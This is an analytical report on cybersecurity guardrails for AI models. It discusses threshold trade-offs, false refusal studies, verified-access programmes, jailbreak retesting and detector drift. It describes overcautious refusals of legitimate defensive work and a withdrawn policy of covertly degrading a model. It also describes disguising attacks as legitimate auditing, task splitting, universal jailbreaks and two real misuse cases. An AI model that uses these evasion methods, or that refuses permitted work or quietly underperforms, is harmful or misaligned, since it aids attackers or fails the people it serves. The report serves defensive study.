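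To test the conjecture, researchers would need to compare several generations of models from the same developer, from before and after it introduced filters, with any filters turned off. Until then, a buyer can ask for the refusal rate of the main model alone rather than assume the conjecture is true or false. That rate matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without its filter.

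## Setting the threshold and counting false refusals

A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider sets the threshold above which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more malicious requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. A bypass rate is hard to interpret without the false refusal rate at the same threshold, because a provider can lower either rate by moving the threshold, which raises the other.

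### How disguises worsen the trade

People write disguised requests to resemble legitimate work, so the two get similar scores. The figures below are invented.

| Block scores above | Plain malicious requests caught | Disguised malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 85% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 95% | 10% |

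A provider that tested only plain requests might set the threshold at 0.7. To catch the same share of disguised requests, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.2, which would flag twenty times as many legitimate requests. If an intruder asks for a network inventory in the same words as an honest administrator, both requests get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

### A million requests a day

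The percentages make the filter look better than it is because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. With the threshold at 0.7, the filter catches 95 of the 100 if they are not obfuscated. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, or about 5,000 harmless requests.

| Malicious requests and threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Malicious share of flagged requests |
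|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Disguised, 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| Disguised, 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Even with plain requests, only about one flag in 54 is correct, so a provider that closed an account after every flag would mostly punish honest users. Disguising malicious requests lowers the number of correct flags to 60, but false alarms stay at 5,000 because legitimate users' requests haven't changed.

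Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 35 more malicious requests but blocks about 95,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 2,700 for each additional malicious request caught. That may be worthwhile if those malicious requests could help someone sabotage a power grid, but probably not if they would produce a list of computers on a network. A provider can therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of request.

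*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests five properties to consider: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last property is a rough estimate of the base rate for that kind of request. If legitimate users almost never make it, a low threshold causes few false refusals.

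The framework ignores the user's stated purpose because attackers can lie about it. Linder and colleagues give an example of two requests for identical actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and fulfilled the other. Ignoring the purpose makes sense when a claim would make a request look more innocent, but a provider could still reasonably refuse someone who openly announces a crime. The ratings are also expert judgements rather than measurements.

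False alarms don't affect all users equally. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests are legitimate security work, and these account for 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms. The false refusal rate is then 20% for security work and about 0.1% for everything else. A provider that published only the 0.5% average would hide the higher rate from security teams.

### False refusals measured from 2024 to 2026

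*CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a test suite from Meta, introduced a false refusal rate for cybersecurity. Its developers already had a set of requests for help with attacks, and added borderline prompts that may sound malicious but are benign. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these borderline prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. CodeLlama-70B also refused an unusually large share of the disguised malicious requests in MalwareBench, 77%, but this may partly reflect a tendency to refuse anything that sounds like security work.

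*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. These rates include vague answers as well as outright refusals.

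Campbell and colleagues attribute the false refusals mainly to vocabulary. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But the overall rate was 12.2%, so only about 120 prompts can have contained such words, and they account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. Most of the false refusals must have had some other cause. The two groups also contained different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

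The models refused more often when students said that they had permission (21.8%, against 11.6% without such a statement). Removing the statement lowered the rate to 13.7%. The paper describes rephrasing the refused prompts, and if the researchers resubmitted only those, some may have been accepted because a model's answers vary. Still, the result suggests that honest users can't count on avoiding refusals by explaining themselves.

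Newer models refuse some kinds of security work almost every time. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 hacking exercises, three times each. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. The exercises are legal, but the requests resemble real attacks, so the providers may well have intended to block them. In a second test, the models had to reconstruct an attack from a company's logs. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 runs and Sol in none, which suggests both systems distinguished this defensive work from attacks fairly well.

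*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including some of the newest, on 430 tasks with known vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers separately asked the model to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do. The researchers classified all 430 requests for explanations and the 157 requests for lower-risk proofs of concept as safe, and the other 703 requests as risky.

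Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, at the low end, refused all the proofs of concept but only five of the 430 requests for an explanation. Claude Opus 5.5, at the high end, must have refused about 209 of the explanation requests, or nearly half. A company that wants a model to check its own code would rarely trigger Astra's filter but would often trigger Opus 5.5's.

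The 62% probably overstates how often users of Opus 5.5 get no help. In nearly all its recorded refusals, the system switched to the older Opus 5, and the test stopped without checking whether Opus 5 could do the job. Some of the refusals may also be correct under the provider's rules. The experts often disagreed about the risk, and only 82% of pairs of ratings fell on the same side of the line between safe and risky.

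Provider filters and switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The main models might have refused some of the same requests, but the filters usually acted first. The false refusal rate for these products therefore depends largely on how the provider trains its classifiers and sets their thresholds.

A better threshold can't fix every error if a classifier scores many harmless requests above harmful ones, because moving the threshold changes how many requests the classifier blocks but not how it ranks them. Claude Opus 4.8's filter blocked 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs and only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones.

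Saebo and colleagues also added an innocent context, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client, to 50 of the tasks. Three of the five models they tested this way changed little. The lab-assignment sentence led to more false refusals in Opus 5.5, whose compliance with safe requests fell from 53% to 37%, and more bypasses in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose refusal of risky requests fell from 55% to 21%.

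### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and security researchers were complaining about its guardrails by the next day. In the TechCrunch report *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

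Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, complained that Anthropic's filter treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work, which led to a downgrade to Opus 4.8. According to AIChief's summary of the TechCrunch report, he called the filter largely "keyword based" but added that such problems are understandable at an early stage. The filter is a set of trained classifiers, but these can also learn to rely too much on vocabulary.

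Attackers can exploit a filter that reacts to wording. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes malware ESET found that contains text meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it.

Anthropic had warned that the guardrails would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, another press report, the company said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and promised to reduce false positives quickly. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false refusal rate. If sessions averaged 20 requests and each request were equally likely to trigger the guardrails, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The rate could also be much higher than average for people like Palmiotti.

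In a later statement, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards "overly broad" and cited this as a sign of their strength. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made its "safety margin", the low-risk requests it deliberately blocks, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary should then reach only low-risk material. Anthropic expected the blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

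The same document describes a case in which closing a bypass increased false refusals. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By the time the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

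Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers aren't meant to block, so these are false refusals by its own standard. It reports that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the new classifier prevented little additional harm, and Anthropic presumably accepted the extra false refusals largely to get the model back into use.

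A reasonable argument for starting with a wide margin is that it allows an earlier release. Anthropic started this way with its biology filter, and estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It later rewrote the biology rules to exempt more benign uses. Most users gain from an earlier release, but the false refusals fall almost entirely on people who work in the blocked subject.

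### Responses between an answer and a refusal

A provider can set two or more thresholds and use a response milder than refusal for prompts that score between them.

One option is for the model to answer only part of a request. If a developer asks for a list of flaws in some code and an exploit for each, the model can list the flaws and suggest fixes without writing the exploits. This works when the harmless part is useful alone. It helps less when a defender needs a demonstration to convince a colleague that a flaw is real. The list could also still help an attacker.

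Another option is to send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Suppose the weaker model gives a useful answer to 80% of the 5,000 legitimate requests flagged in the earlier example. Only 1,000 legitimate requests are then left without a useful answer, so the provider can set a lower threshold for the stronger model if the weaker one is safe enough.

The provider also has to decide whether to tell the user about a downgrade or block. Fable 5 originally came with a policy, unrelated to cybersecurity, of covertly making the model less effective for some AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had withdrawn it, and Willison (2026) quotes the company admitting to WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden downgrade gives attackers less feedback, but honest users may trust a bad answer or spend hours looking for their own mistake. In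 security work, that could leave a system exposed. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* suggests that defenders can treat a visible block as a sign of a problem in the code.

The timing of a refusal also matters, especially for agents. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, so an honest user would have paid for a lot of unfinished work. In 12 runs with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra, the system refused only after the agent had left a working proof or exploit in its files, so the refusal wasted the user's time without withholding the harmful result.

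### Verified access for defenders

For dual-use work, the provider can ask for verification and then apply a more permissive threshold to the verified account. Anthropic and OpenAI run such programmes, whose terms have changed several times during 2026. The table gives the most recent terms from their help pages.

| Type of access | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
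| Defensive work | Defense Access, open to applicants on Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans and to API customers | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra |
| Authorised attacks | Red Team Access, for Enterprise and API customers | Daybreak Red, with fewer refusals on models including Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
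| Most restricted | Specialized Access, for Enterprise and API customers | GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red customers with separate approval for that model |

Anthropic's three tiers apply from Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards. OpenAI puts malware analysis and incident response under Blue, and penetration testing and exploit development under Red, which requires stronger verification. In OpenAI's Codex app, approved users can turn on the reduced refusals for a single request. This is sensible because the rest of the account's work keeps the normal safeguards.

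Kassianik and colleagues provide the best available measurement of what verification changes. After their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the hacking exercises rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. They caution that other things may have changed between the two runs. Something else probably did, because Sol's score on the defensive investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and verification shouldn't make a model worse at reading logs. But Sol had refused 106 of the original 117 attempts, so most of the increase is hard to explain without a large drop in refusals.

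The most common objection is that verification excludes small teams. A two-person testing firm on Anthropic's Team plan can apply for Defense Access but would need an Enterprise or API account to apply for Red Team Access. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that a well-known company can meet more easily than a freelancer. The students in the study by Campbell and colleagues were doing real defensive work but might have had trouble proving it.

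People who use a model through another company's product also depend on that company. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a blocked user reports that Anthropic referred them back to Cursor, which had no application form. Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now accepts applications through third-party tools that support the programme, though not for Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier version of the application page, also excluded organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Some security teams want such contracts because their work is sensitive.

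Verification also takes time. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide applications within two business days, which is far too slow during an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, leading models refused to help with some of the defence, and according to Saebo and colleagues, Hugging Face switched to self-hosted open-weight models. A security team is therefore better off applying before an emergency and keeping a second model available. Attackers can use the same open models, three of which refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests in *CyberDualEval*, so strict filters on closed models may inconvenience defenders more than some attackers.

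A provider can also avoid verifying every user by building a strong model into a product with a narrow purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in Claude Security and would come to partners' defence tools. This could help small teams that would struggle to qualify for direct access, although they could do only what the product allows.

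The other main objection is that a verified account is worth stealing. OpenAI tells individuals to check that they have verified their identity and set up Advanced Account Security and hardware security keys (physical devices for signing in). A hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or someone who takes over a computer after its owner has signed in.

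In the invented example, suppose verification removes 3,000 of the 5,000 daily false alarms. Suppose also that 5 of the 100 malicious requests come from stolen verified accounts, and the filter no longer blocks any of those 5. If none of the malicious requests is obfuscated, the number of missed attacks rises from 5 to about 10. A provider might well accept five more missed attacks to avoid 3,000 false refusals, but not if verified accounts can use its most dangerous capabilities. It should still block the worst requests from verified users, and monitor their accounts more closely than ordinary ones.

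## Retesting after release against people who adapt

A fixed test set includes only one or a few attempts at each disguised request. After release, a person can reword a refused request and try again, learning a little from each refusal about what the guardrail recognises. A guardrail with a low bypass rate on the test set can therefore still fail against someone persistent.

### How repeated attempts add up

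If each attempt has a probability p of getting past the guardrail, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of bypassing the guardrail, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one bypass is about 63%. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

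Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps sending the same blocked request will mostly get the same refusal. In the extreme case, a guardrail always blocks 99 disguises out of 100 and always passes the other one, so repeating a blocked disguise never succeeds. Learning from refusals raises the chance of success. If that chance starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every refusal, the probability of at least one success exceeds 50% at the 29th attempt.

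A provider can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts. If it closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance of success per account is just under 10%, though someone with ten accounts is back to 100 attempts. By the same formula, repeated attempts also make detection more likely. A person who succeeds on the hundredth attempt has left 99 failures in the logs, and a monitor that flags 5% of failures would almost certainly flag at least one of them, provided that its misses are independent too.

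In its Astra system card, OpenAI reports a fixed test and an adaptive one, both on the main model without its filters. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. *Path to Astra* reports refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber jailbreak tests. If those tests used prompts like the fixed ones, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

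The adaptive attackers can respond to the model's answers over several messages, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of n attempts. Astra improved on earlier models here too, and this is better evidence because OpenAI had not trained Astra against these attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), such results vary more when n is large, partly because the grader also has to judge every attempt correctly.

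### What expert testers found

Expert testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one disguise that works across most prohibited requests. OpenAI concentrates on these because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of steps. It argues that if every step needed its own disguise, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. That holds if one refusal ends the job. If the attacker can retry refused steps, 50 steps with a 50% chance of success per attempt take about 100 attempts on average, though about half of those attempts would fail, which the provider could notice.

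For GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computation equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It scored each jailbreak by the share of tasks an attacker could complete in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with all the safeguards running. With the best jailbreak, an attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

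The UK AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards in several rounds. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

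Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute's testers could read the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and they got the classifiers' labels immediately. An outsider would probably need longer than a few hours. Still, the 0% applies to one known jailbreak, and the institute's findings show that it is a poor guide to jailbreaks the automated search hadn't found.

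| System | Testers and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search, over 700,000 chip-hours | Best jailbreak completed 10.0% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute, several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations, over a month | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | Governments, private organisations and Anthropic staff, thousands of hours in total | No universal jailbreak by the end of June 2026 |
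| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own search, including at least 200,000 chip-hours of automated testing | New jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, for which OpenAI added mitigations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the Fable 5 testing effort and predicts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The UK institute also took part in that testing. Its different results for the two companies' systems may mean that Fable 5's safeguards were harder to break, but neither company says how many hours the institute spent, and its testers may not have had the same access to both systems.

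The last two rows should also be read with care. OpenAI's own testers used the model's private reasoning and internal policies, while the outside organisations got feedback on which layer had blocked them. The outside result also counts only jailbreaks that unlocked prohibited behaviour without making the model much worse at the task, so a disguise that produced one dangerous program might not qualify.

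### Why hours can say more than a percentage

A percentage score depends on which prompts the tester chose. The hours experts need to find a bypass more closely reflect the effort an attack takes. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the average result across other disguises no longer matters to them. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a disguise. The disguise barely reduced the model's performance, so blocking was the only remaining protection.

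Hours of testing without a success also give a rough upper limit on the discovery rate. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. By the rule of thumb for zero results, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000 hours, or one per 1,000 hours. If 200 attackers then spent five hours each, the chance that at least one would find a universal jailbreak could be as high as 63%, and that person could share it with the rest.

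This calculation assumes that attackers have the testers' skill and access and that discoveries come at a steady rate. Neither is certain, and discoveries were uneven in Anthropic's 2025 public test, where all the successes came in the last two days. A figure in hours therefore needs context, such as who the testers were, what they could see, and whether the developer was changing the guardrail during the test.

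### How a detector loses accuracy

The experts in these tests set out to break one system. Attacks also change gradually as people drop disguises that have stopped working and share new ones. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how these changes affect a detector, using about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones dated from February to December 2023.

The paper describes the data as real user interactions, but that is only partly true of the jailbreaks. The researchers made about 3,000 of them by sampling ten a day from 76 templates on a public website, favouring templates that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and adding a harmful request to each. They relabelled by hand 900 more from another collection. The benign prompts are real messages to a chatbot.

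Piet and colleagues trained a small jailbreak detector on the first month of prompts and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then tried retraining the detector every week, using either the correct labels for all the new prompts or labels the detector had assigned itself.

| Jailbreaks caught, with 1% of benign prompts flagged | First trained on one month | First trained on one week |
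|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.5% |

After a month of initial training, retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on the correct ones. The gain from retraining was larger at a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.1% of benign prompts, where weekly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.8% to 99.7%. Self-labelling works when attacks change slowly, because this week's jailbreaks still resemble last week's and the detector labels most of them correctly. After only one week of initial training, the detector mislabelled more prompts, was then retrained on those errors, and ended up slightly worse than it would have been without retraining.

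The retrained detector also missed most jailbreaks that looked quite different. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were missing from the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

A second method, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable disguise from the request, puts ten other harmful requests into the same disguise, and checks whether the model answers those too. This is too slow to run on every message, and at a 1% false positive rate it would flag too many honest users for automatic blocking, but it can find new disguises for a person to review. To use it for coding requests, a provider would need a judge that recognises malicious code. The method would still miss harmless wording written for one particular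 program, because such a request has no reusable part.

A guardrail under deliberate attack would probably decline faster than this study found. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it, and they left out conversations. An attacker who knew that a detector learned from its own labels could also send many disguised requests that it already let through, training it to treat them as harmless.

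### Two cases of real misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. It presented the work as legitimate defensive testing and split it into tasks that looked routine. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and, over about ten days, determined its extent, closed the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

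The campaign's disguise combined a false professional setting, a task split into parts and an agent, which most test sets cover separately, if at all. A low bypass rate on single messages would therefore have been weak evidence that a model would resist this campaign. Monitoring across requests detected it, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

The second case comes from *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), which reports research by the security company Cato Networks. A Russian-speaking criminal posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum in March 2026, and less than three months later he was selling a tool that used jailbroken Claude models to look for weaknesses in websites. He disguised the attacks as professional security auditing.

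Cato's researchers discovered the tool through the seller's forum posts. Mascellino mentions no response from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the company had already detected the accounts or has since blocked the technique. The seller advertised a 90% success rate for one method, but nobody has checked it.

A test of one model would miss two features of this tool. Its customers don't need to know how to disguise a request, because the seller has done it for them. The seller also recommended other companies' models for requests that Claude refused. One provider's refusal therefore protects a target only if the attacker's other models also refuse or are too weak to help.

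### What account measures can add

The seller said he bought his access to Claude from a reseller for $4. At that price, the ten accounts needed for 100 attempts in the earlier example would cost $40. Closing an account is therefore a weak deterrent unless the provider can recognise the same person on the next account, perhaps from payment details or similar patterns of requests.

Instead of closing an account, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to the most sensitive capabilities, or prompt the user to apply for verified access. Verified access is useful for someone whose honest security work keeps triggering the filter. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work. A provider should therefore have a person review the evidence before it closes an account, and let the user appeal.

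### Keeping the guardrail up to date

Maintenance starts with logging each blocked or suspicious exchange. The provider should keep the full text, any files and commands, the account, and the versions and thresholds of every layer, because otherwise nobody can reproduce a bypass after an update. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks, and says that this has real drawbacks with customers. Outside reports should go into the same log. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers.

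The next step is to triage findings by severity, and Anthropic's draft scale is a starting point. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. A common scale would also help governments and other developers compare severity, which they had no agreed way to do when the US government restricted Fable 5 over one narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

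A provider can usually patch a separate classifier first, because retraining the main model takes much longer. The patch should cover the kind of request, since an attacker can get around a block on the reported wording by changing it slightly. Even with a good patch, repeated attempts may eventually succeed. The patch for Amazon's technique on Fable 5 blocks it in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker.

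The provider then has to retest the whole system against old and new disguises. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new techniques. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, but the search found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. If OpenAI had only rerun the old ones, it would have concluded that the guardrail was holding. The provider then adds the new disguises to the test set for the next round, keeping a few back from the people who train the filters.

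Providers also need to recheck false refusals after each patch, using legitimate requests that closely resemble the attacks and a recent sample of ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. A lot of that activity could be legitimate work, so the figure shows that the safeguards became stricter but not how much more misuse they stopped. If false refusals rise sharply, the provider can keep the patch until it has a more precise replacement.

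Finally, the provider should disclose what it found to the person who reported the problem, warn anyone whose systems an attacker may have reached, and alert other developers if the technique might work on their models. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. A public notice can give the problem's severity, the effort an attack takes, the range of tasks affected and the status of the fix without describing how the prompt was disguised.

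### Models that anyone can download

Most of this procedure depends on the provider running the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer without the external filters. The developer then has no logs to study, no account to restrict and no way to patch the downloaded copies. A user can make thousands of attempts unobserved, and can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals so that they no longer need to obfuscate their prompts.

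A company that hosts an open-weight model can still add filters and monitor accounts. A tester can measure how well that service resists disguised requests, but the result applies only to the service. To test the model itself, a tester should measure refusals without any filter and allow many attempts. The tester should also test what the model can do after someone has deliberately removed its refusal training, since attackers can do the same.

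A jailbreak of a closed model adds little risk if a freely available open-weight model can already write the same program, so a new open-weight release can suddenly change what a closed provider should prioritize. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who kept the old files can go on using them, so the most demanding tests have to come before release.
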